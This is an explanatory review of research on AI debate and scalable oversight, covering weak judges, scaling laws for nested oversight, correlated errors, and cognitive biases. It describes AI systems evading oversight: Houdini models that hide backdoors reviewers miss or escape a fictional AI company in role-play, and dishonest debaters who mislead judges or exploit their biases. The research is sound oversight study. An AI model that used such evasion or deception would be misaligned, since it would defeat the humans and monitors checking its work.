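| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
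| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three pairs a good deal and did not help two. The first figure in the gains column, for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge, is probably too high. That gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, and Elasky and colleagues treat this as the safer estimate. With that estimate, the three gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

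In the three successful pairs, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which it rejected right ones hardly changed. Consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with whatever the strong model had written. The critic gave them a specific reason to reject a solution, such as an input on which the program would fail or an example grid that the proposed rule could not explain. The critic seldom made up faults in correct solutions, and most of its mistakes were approvals of wrong ones.

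Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. When it saw only the proposed solutions to puzzles, it rejected many correct ones, perhaps because it could solve few of the puzzles itself. After it read the critic's opening statement, its approval rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones, so the critic helped it accept correct solutions rather than catch wrong ones.

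Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the gain. On two of the code pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with an independent solution and defence. This did not significantly change the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's first statement did as well as judges who read the full debate, and in the three successful pairs the two groups gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. To get one reliable verdict per answer, the arrangement that works and needs the least compute is a solution, one independent critique and a judge. Elasky and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to training, where the later speeches might help in ways their test can't detect.

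### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference between the successful and unsuccessful pairs by two conditions, and think both have to hold.

A critic helps the judge only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. To compare the two, the critic's agreements and disagreements were scored in the same way as the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. In the three successful pairs, the critic was well ahead. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly behind the judge, and in the small Qwen pair it was ahead by only 0.7 points, so neither judge had anything to gain from the critiques. It was not enough for the critic to be better than the judge at solving problems, or better at checking solutions than at producing them, since both were true in all five pairs.

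The judge also has to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. To see whether judges did this, Elasky and colleagues scored samples of verdicts on questions such as whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge nearly always had. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, 31% after a full debate, and 16% when it read only the critic's opening statement. When a critic was present, it mostly summarised what each side had said. Each percentage comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, so it could be off by ten points or more, but the fall from 82% to 16% is much larger than that.

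Elasky and colleagues also reran the judging for the Qwen3.5-122B debaters with a judge of the same size, and with the simpler instructions. These left out the original directions to distrust the proposer's defence and to test every solution on a worked example.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
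| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores barely move, but the consultancy scores rise with a better judge or better instructions, which shrinks debate's gain over consultancy. This is consistent with the idea that the judge draws on the critic's ability, since a judge already as good as the critic has little to gain from it. It also means that the size of a reported gain depends a good deal on how much effort went into the comparison. However, the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because it more often returned verdicts the software couldn't read.

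Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis. The two conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show that either would matter without the other. Both failures were on code and both judges were small models, so general ability might explain the result as well as anything more specific. The two null results also don't rule out a small gain, because the experiment would probably have missed one below 3 to 5 points. A developer could still use the conditions as a quick test before relying on debate, by measuring on a sample of problems whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge does any checking.

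### Maths, and a complaint about the score

Elasky and colleagues left maths out of the May 2026 paper because a right final answer can come with a bad argument, and a critic may approve a wrong answer after a superficial check. In one trial, a debater answered 300 to a puzzle about handing out candies to 25 students. The critic called the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified, but the official answer was different. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added maths after correcting many of the answer keys, and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The scores below are macro-F1.

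| Subject | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
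| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In maths, consultancy gave the worst score for all three pairs, because hearing the strong model defend a wrong solution led judges to accept it. Debate may therefore beat consultancy only because it does less harm than an unopposed defence. Compared with letting the judge read only the solution, full debate scores 15 to 19 points higher in three rows of the table and about 5 points higher in the maths row for Qwen3.5-122B. In the other four rows it makes no real difference or is slightly worse. The gpt-oss pair's gain in maths disappears on this stricter comparison.

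A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts more evenly between approval and rejection. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate might look better even if neither judge could tell right from wrong. The team replied with plain accuracy, where the gains from debate were about 11 points for both pairs on the puzzles, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 5.0 and 2.5 in maths. All five are statistically significant, so the finding also holds for plain accuracy, though the maths gains are modest.

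Faulty answer keys can also distort these results. In the team's earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved programs marked wrong 90% of the time after a debate and 30% of the time when they saw only the program. Many of these programs were reasonable. One task asked for a list covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which makes ten dates, but the official test required nine. Both debaters correctly wrote programs that gave ten and the judge agreed with them, but all three were marked wrong, which lowered debate's measured accuracy. An automated review found faults in 57% of the tasks.

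### Quoting and checking

The gains in the early experiments came mostly from showing the judge text it could not otherwise see. Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. A language model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, which left the dishonest debater free to make things up. In a survey during the project, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mainly on quotations.

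Model judges also seem to gain little from watching one debater expose the other's mistakes. If they gained much, they should be more accurate after rebuttals, but Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters are human. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other.

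Having an opponent helped judges in a way that quotation alone did not. Consultants could also quote from the story, yet human judges were ten points less accurate after consultancy than after debate, both in Michael and colleagues' experiment with human debaters and in Khan and colleagues' with models. A dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that would have exposed it, but in a debate the opponent had a reason to quote that passage. This benefit would matter for any question that depends on more documents than a person can read. It requires that the deciding evidence can be quoted and that the judge can trust the quotation, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that a person supervising a superhuman model would have such a guarantee.

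The early results give less evidence that debate helps judges check answers better. Arguments added nothing for Parrish and colleagues' judges, who already had the evidence, and little or nothing for Kenton and colleagues' judges. The best evidence of better checking is the three large gains that Elasky and colleagues report, because their judge could see the whole problem and solution.

Even these gains may come more from the judge trusting the critic than from checking its claims. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge simply adopted the critic's opinion. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (roughly, its rate of correct verdicts) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference is due to question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on harder questions.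 But Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time, despite instructions to check. The questionnaire does not settle whether the gains came from checking, because the published rates of checking cover only the verdicts that the judges got right.

The two explanations predict the same result as long as the critic is honest. The critics in this experiment were free to agree and had no reason to mislead anyone, and the commenter said the format sounded more like a grader with extra help than an adversarial debate. A judge who checks should resist a deceptive critic, while a judge who defers would approve whatever the critic wanted approved.

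## How large a difference in ability can be bridged?

The value of debate for oversight depends on how well the judge performs as the debaters become more capable relative to it. The five pairs of models tested by Elasky and colleagues can't show this. Debate helped the pair with the widest gap in problems solved alone, but it helped only one of the two pairs with a gap of about 9 points. The critic's advantage over the judge better predicted whether debate helped. Measuring how success changes with the gap requires many models of different ability playing the same game, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used 14.

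### Rating both sides

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the model it oversees the Houdini, whose aim is to get past the Guard. Nearly every model plays both roles against the others, and from the win rates the researchers compute two Elo ratings for each model, one as Guard (*G*) and one as Houdini (*H*). The Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

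With equal ratings the exponent is 0, so the Guard wins half the time. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 800 points behind, its chance is 1/101, or about 1%.

The researchers then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They expect skill at any game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once there is nothing left to learn. They tested this with a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the ratings followed the expected shape, levelling off once the programs used this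 strategy.

The debate game used 20 questions from each of four sets. One model argued both sides over three rounds. The judge played the Guard and won by choosing the right answer. The other three games tested different kinds of oversight. The table gives success rates when the Guards can work in several stages, which the next part explains.

| Game | How the Houdini wins | As general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
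|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge picks the wrong answer | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | It survives as a secret killer among five villagers | Both improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | It hides a fault in a program and the reviewer misses it | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | It escapes from a fictional AI company in a role-play | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

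The debaters' level ratings are encouraging for debate, and its supporters would predict them when one model argues both sides. Judges and debaters followed this pattern on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither judges' nor debaters' ratings changed much with ability.

At a 400-point gap, the judge wins 51.7% of debates, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The win rates in the other games are lower, but they aren't directly comparable because a player who moves at random almost never wins those games.

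### Supervising in stages

Nested oversight can divide a large difference in ability into smaller stages. A trusted model supervises one slightly stronger than itself, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each stage. Engels and colleagues calculate this product for 1 to 20 equal stages and choose the number of stages that gives the highest chance of success.

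Suppose that in some game, each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. To bridge a general gap of *D* points in *n* stages, the chance of success is

$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - 400)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

If *D* is 400, a single stage uses up the Guard's whole advantage and leaves it a 50% chance of winning. With two stages, each Guard is still 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all the Guards win falls to 56%, because the extra stage adds more risk than the shorter steps remove.

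| General gap | Success in one stage | Best number of stages | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |

Bridging a wide gap in steps greatly improves the chance of success, but that chance still falls as the gap grows. The best step here is always 200 points, so doubling the gap doubles the number of steps and squares the chance of success. Shorter steps don't help, because no step is certain to succeed and more of them are needed.

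Adding stages can also lower the chance of success. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, it has a 9% chance of bridging 400 points in one stage, but only a 6% chance in two stages, with a 24% chance at each. Engels and colleagues prove that one stage is best in that case. When Guards gain skill faster than Houdinis, as in debate and Mafia, later stages are easier and the best number of stages grows with the gap. In backdoor code, Houdinis gain skill faster, so two stages are best only over a limited range of gaps. In all four games, the estimated success rate generally falls as the final model gets stronger.

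These rates are far from the standards used in other areas of engineering. Engels and colleagues cite US nuclear reactors, whose risk of core damage must stay below one in 10,000 a year. A developer would also have to repeat the oversight process for each new generation of models. Even with a 90% chance of success each time, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure would be below half.

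### What a game rating leaves out

The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate the fitted lines and assume that no rating levels off. The strongest of the 14 models was a version of GPT-4o, far behind today's models. Engels and colleagues also ran only single-stage games, and calculated the nested results as though the stages were independent. In practice, a Guard that missed a hidden flaw would approve a flawed model as the next Guard.

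A higher rating does not always mean more skill at evading oversight. In the backdoor code game, a Houdini had to write a fault that passed the ordinary tests and misbehaved on one chosen input. Stronger models succeeded more often, which raised their ratings. But reviewers missed working backdoors no more often when a stronger model had written them. The rating therefore measured programming ability, and is weak evidence of how well a strong model could deceive a reviewer. In the wargames, the Houdini only described its plans, and a third model decided whether it had escaped.

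The scale of general ability is also flawed, because it relies on Chatbot Arena ratings, which measure what users prefer. Wen and colleagues found that training a model on Arena votes made people approve more of its wrong answers, so a high rating may partly reflect how well a model pleases judges.

A single number for the gap also hides which abilities differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* argues that future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge together, so experiments should make the judge weaker in several ways at once. Its experiments pair the same debater with different judges and measure each judge's accuracy on the topics before any debate. Jiang and colleagues also changed only the judge. Their cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but did worse than debate with stronger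 ones, so the best design may depend on how weak the judge is.

So the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages. A wider gap makes oversight harder in every game, and a wide gap is easier to bridge in games that favour the Guard. The 51.7% figure is not an estimate of the chance that debate would control a real system.

### When judge and debater make the same mistakes

Elo ratings predict outcomes only from the difference in strength, but a judge can also fail because it shares the debaters' blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduces a measure of this overlap.

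Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would be right or wrong together on 82%. Suppose that in fact both are right on 85% and both wrong on 5%, for a total of 90%. That is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, or 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap. CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), the measure Goel and colleagues use, refines this calculation by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking account of the probability each model gives to each option.

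In one study, nine models judged written answers by 39 models to hard problem-solving questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since a good judge resembles other good models, but after allowing for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51% when the same questions were multiple choice.

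Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

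Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By the researchers' formula, the three judges were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, so a panel of strong judges from rival companies is less of a safeguard than it seems.

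Shared mistakes do the most harm in a debate when the critic is free to agree with the proposer. If both miss an error, the judge hears no objection, and a judge with the same blind spot won't notice the error either. When the rules assign the two debaters rival answers, one of them has to argue for the right answer, though the judge may still find the shared mistake more convincing.

Most experiments can't measure how large a difference in ability can be bridged, because the judge and debaters are closely related models. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, each of the five pairs came from a single family, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar limitation in their training experiment, whose judge and debater have similar architectures and training data. A person overseeing a superhuman model would have much less in common with it. That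 might make oversight harder, since a smaller model may find a related model's reasoning easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues think shared errors are a more likely effect of using related models, and planned to test pairs from different families.

Some evidence suggests that a judge works better when it is dissimilar to the debaters. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and small open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). A weak judge from another family therefore makes mostly mistakes that strong debaters don't share and might correct. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker models that had been trained on the task. The strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, above the 79.2% of their weaker teachers, and rose more when student and teacher made different mistakes.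 These are correlations, and neither study tested debate, but using a judge from another family would be a simple precaution.

### A judge who can check only a little

In a small experiment from April 2026, letting a judge look up a few things to make up for missing information made its judgments worse. The debates concerned three fictional worlds, each with a page-long description written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and argued for rival answers over three rounds. One of the 106 questions asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading state's economy. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the economy by forcing the state to learn to smelt iron.

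The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the model a fixed number of questions about whether the description supported a particular claim. Each reply was yes, no or not addressed. The judge was either Llama 3.3 70B itself or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
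|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

On the same debates, the small 8B judge with no checks was wrong about ten times as often as the large one. The gap in ability may explain this, or the 8B model may be too weak to judge any debater's arguments well.

With two checks, the large judge's wrong verdicts rose from 6 to about 30 out of 318. In roughly 60% of the cases where checking turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, this judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and received a misleading "no". It once asked whether the description said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". When checking led the small judge to abandon a correct verdict,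 in about 80% of cases it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the liar and concluded that the liar was right.

*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal for a larger version of the experiment, describes a U-shaped curve in which accuracy falls with a few checks and recovers with many. It acknowledges that the effect may be an artefact of the design, since the unreliable replies caused much of the drop. The recovery is also uncertain because the experiment ran only 39 debates with 20 checks, and a judge with a 1.9% error rate would get all 39 right nearly half the time. The experiment did not include a judge who answered without a debate, so it shows that a few checks can reduce accuracy in a debate, but not that the judge would have done better without one. The follow-up would add larger judges and debaters that choose the most convincing of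 several drafts.

The result does not necessarily contradict the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) that a judge needs to read very little, because the experiment used a different setup. In their protocol, the honest opponent tells the judge where to look, and what the judge finds there is always correct. In the experiment, the judge chose its own questions from six speeches and sometimes got a false reply. The experiment did not try letting each debater name the claim to check, which would be closer to the theory. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* addresses false replies with a protocol in which Bob may rewrite the answers to a small fraction of the judge's possible questions, so Alice has to argue in a way that allows for some of those answers being wrong.

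## Do arguments overcome what judges already believe?

A judge can follow every step of a debate and still reach the wrong verdict because of a false prior belief. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. More capable judges may still have this bias. This is a problem for training because a debater could learn what its judges believe and win by agreeing with them.

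Most experiments avoid the influence of prior beliefs by using questions on which judges have no opinion, such as the plot of an obscure story. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (accepted by NeurIPS in 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used questions on which judges already had opinions. They recorded each judge's belief before the debate, then counted how many judges changed their minds and in which direction.

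### A hundred claims about unfamiliar science

The researchers chose ten scientific developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of narrower true and false statements, 100 pairs in all. Each false narrow statement fits the false general one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find it easy to believe that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The statement marked true is that the country banned such flights, constraining an existing market.

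Each participant chose between the two general statements, and the researchers kept the numbers holding true and false beliefs roughly equal. Participants next chose between two narrow statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate, or questioned a consultant who argued for an assigned answer, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates, in three rounds of at most 100 words per speech, without knowing what the judge believed. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments, one per person, and more than 75,000 by models.

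Two groups in the table later discussed the debate with others. Their figures come from the verdicts they gave before that discussion.

| What the judge did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, later talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
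| Read a debate, later talked to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The 16-point rise among the 92 people who only read a debate is the study's main result (p = 0.028). Consultancy, in which people heard only one side, did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did (58 to 68).

A final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers, and 92 random guesses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. But the judges were not simply becoming unsure and guessing, because then about 19 of the 38 who began with the right answer would have dropped it, and only four did.

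Combining the last two groups in the table with the main group helps estimate the size of the effect. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after debate, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The gain is about ten points instead of 16, but with this many people the final accuracy is clearly better than chance. About four in ten people were still wrong after the debate.

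Prior beliefs still had much of their influence after debate. In the main group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among the 45 people who began with the false general belief, and from 62% to 70% among the 47 who began with the true one. Debate corrected more errors among people who held the false belief, but their accuracy remained below the 50% expected from guessing. These subgroup changes are not statistically significant on their own.

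Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting a belief about one claim changes beliefs about related claims. Another 89 people read a debate about one narrow claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. The 95% interval for the 58.4% figure is 49% to 67%, so this is only weak evidence that people revised their general belief.

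The debates themselves may explain part of the low accuracy. Debaters relied on their own knowledge, and participants had to promise not to look anything up, whereas the human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues could read verified quotations and reached 88%. The answer key may also be unreliable, since no specialist checked the statements. On 3D printing, the general statement marked as true is that the technology has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A participant who distinguishes printed tissue from a working organ might reasonably pick the statement marked as false.

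Confident verdicts were right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it with others, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard almost three-quarters of the total.

### Judges that already know the answer

Model judges gave mixed results. In the table below they judged the same debates without any instruction about what to believe.

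| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for the small Gemma model are statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly misses significance (p = 0.068), and its accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The larger models had probably seen the facts in training, so debate could add little. Khan and colleagues' model judges, which did not have access to the answers in advance, gained a lot from debate.

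Carro and colleagues set model judges' starting beliefs by writing either the true or the false general belief into their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% with the false belief and rose from 91% to 93% with the true one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with the false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% with the true one, as one would expect of a judge that defers to the only side it hears. Results for other models given the false belief varied, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rising from 4% to 20% and GPT-5.2's falling from 17% to 6%.

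These results are weak evidence of how models revise their own beliefs. The judge was instructed to respond from an assigned perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following its assigned role.

### Familiar controversies

People may hold on harder to beliefs about subjects they care about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used such subjects in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their human judges assessed a balanced set of true and false claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. The AI advisers could cite evidence, but the judges could not open the sources. As in the later study, the researchers compared judges who initially held mainstream views with judges who were sceptical of those views.

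Debate also beat consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro and colleagues, who compared that study with their own 2026 experiment, report that its human judges started out more accurate and gained less. The direction of the effect was the same in both studies, across familiar and unfamiliar subjects, but the results for model judges conflict. In the earlier study, models given human-like personas outperformed both people and models without personas, whereas the belief-prompted judges in the 2026 study ended up close to human accuracy. Carro and colleagues suspect that the prompts in the two studies differed in how strongly they overrode what the models knew.

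The 2025 team repeated the test using only model judges, on 146 true and 37 false climate claims. A judge that called every claim true would be right about 80% of the time.

### When the judge knows what the model thinks

All these experiments give the judge a wrong adviser half the time. In practice, reviewers mostly face a model they know is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and made its answers right on exactly three questions in four.

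In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after chatting with a GPT-3.5 model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant in the planned test. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, so it needs replicating, though Kenton and colleagues saw something similar with model judges.

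People in the second study had far more time. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, and could research each one online for about 20 minutes after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and a separate group of ten people who used no AI scored 73%. Specialists judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help a non-expert, which may explain why the list did not improve scores.

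More worryingly, participants were surer of the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one claim in the AI's explanation and counted it as support for the conclusion. They add that this can happen even if a judge doesn't see the model's answer. Someone hired to assess whether a very capable model is safe may already expect the model to say that it is, and expect that answer to be right.

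They also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that people did well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that no longer improves on the model alone once the model knows everything they know.

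These results can be reconciled with Carro and colleagues'. In both studies, arguments for both answers most helped people who were leaning towards the wrong one. The studies differ in how often the adviser is right. A judge who always trusts the adviser would be right 50% of the time with a consultant assigned an answer to defend, but 75% of the time with Recchia and colleagues' model, and neither of Recchia and colleagues' methods beat 75%.

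### Debaters who play on judges' biases

In the studies so far, the debaters simply argued for their side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had one debater use techniques that exploit known weaknesses in human judgment. The debates were about four detective puzzles with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both worked from the same facts and could not invent new ones.

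The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

- Anchoring repositions information the side has already introduced, so that an early impression colours what follows.
- Verbosity makes the speeches longer and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies, such as the straw man and the false dilemma, replace sound reasoning.
- Jargon dresses the same argument in technical or legal language.

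Including the four unaltered debates, there were 68 versions, and 369 people each judged one. The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would normally win half its debates would win about 59% with one of the techniques. The estimated shift ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of the four estimates was statistically significant alone, because each was based on a fraction of the participants.

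The study gave the techniques to the truthful side as often as to the other, and its main analysis pools the two. It therefore shows that style can weaken the link between winning and being right, but not that lies gain more from style than truth does. The study included no debates in which both sides used the techniques, as two copies of a trained model would be expected to do. In such debates the effects might partly cancel. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the techniques by hand and did not tailor them to individual judges. But they kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had pushed none the other way, so the figure applies to techniques selected to work.

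Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story kept the same order throughout, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may have been easier to solve.

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Only 30% could say which side was using a technique, and those people had chosen that side less often (48% against 63%). This could mean that recognising a technique protects against it, or that people who had already decided against a debater were readier to call that debater biased.

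Of the 242 participants who explained their answers, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did best with quotations. Liu and colleagues propose borrowing checklists from research on courtroom judges, so that a judge of AI debates would have to rate the evidence, the logic and the replies before reaching a verdict, but nobody has tested this on AI debates.

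None of these studies tests a debater that can identify a judge's false belief and appeal to it. Carro and colleagues' debaters did not know what the judge believed, and Liu and colleagues' debaters used general-purpose techniques. There is evidence, however, that arguments can shift a false belief when no debater is catering to it.

### Adding more judges

Judges who are right 59% of the time still reward honesty on average if their errors are random, and averaging over many verdicts or many judges then cancels out the errors. But if the errors come from a belief that most judges share, averaging makes the result worse.

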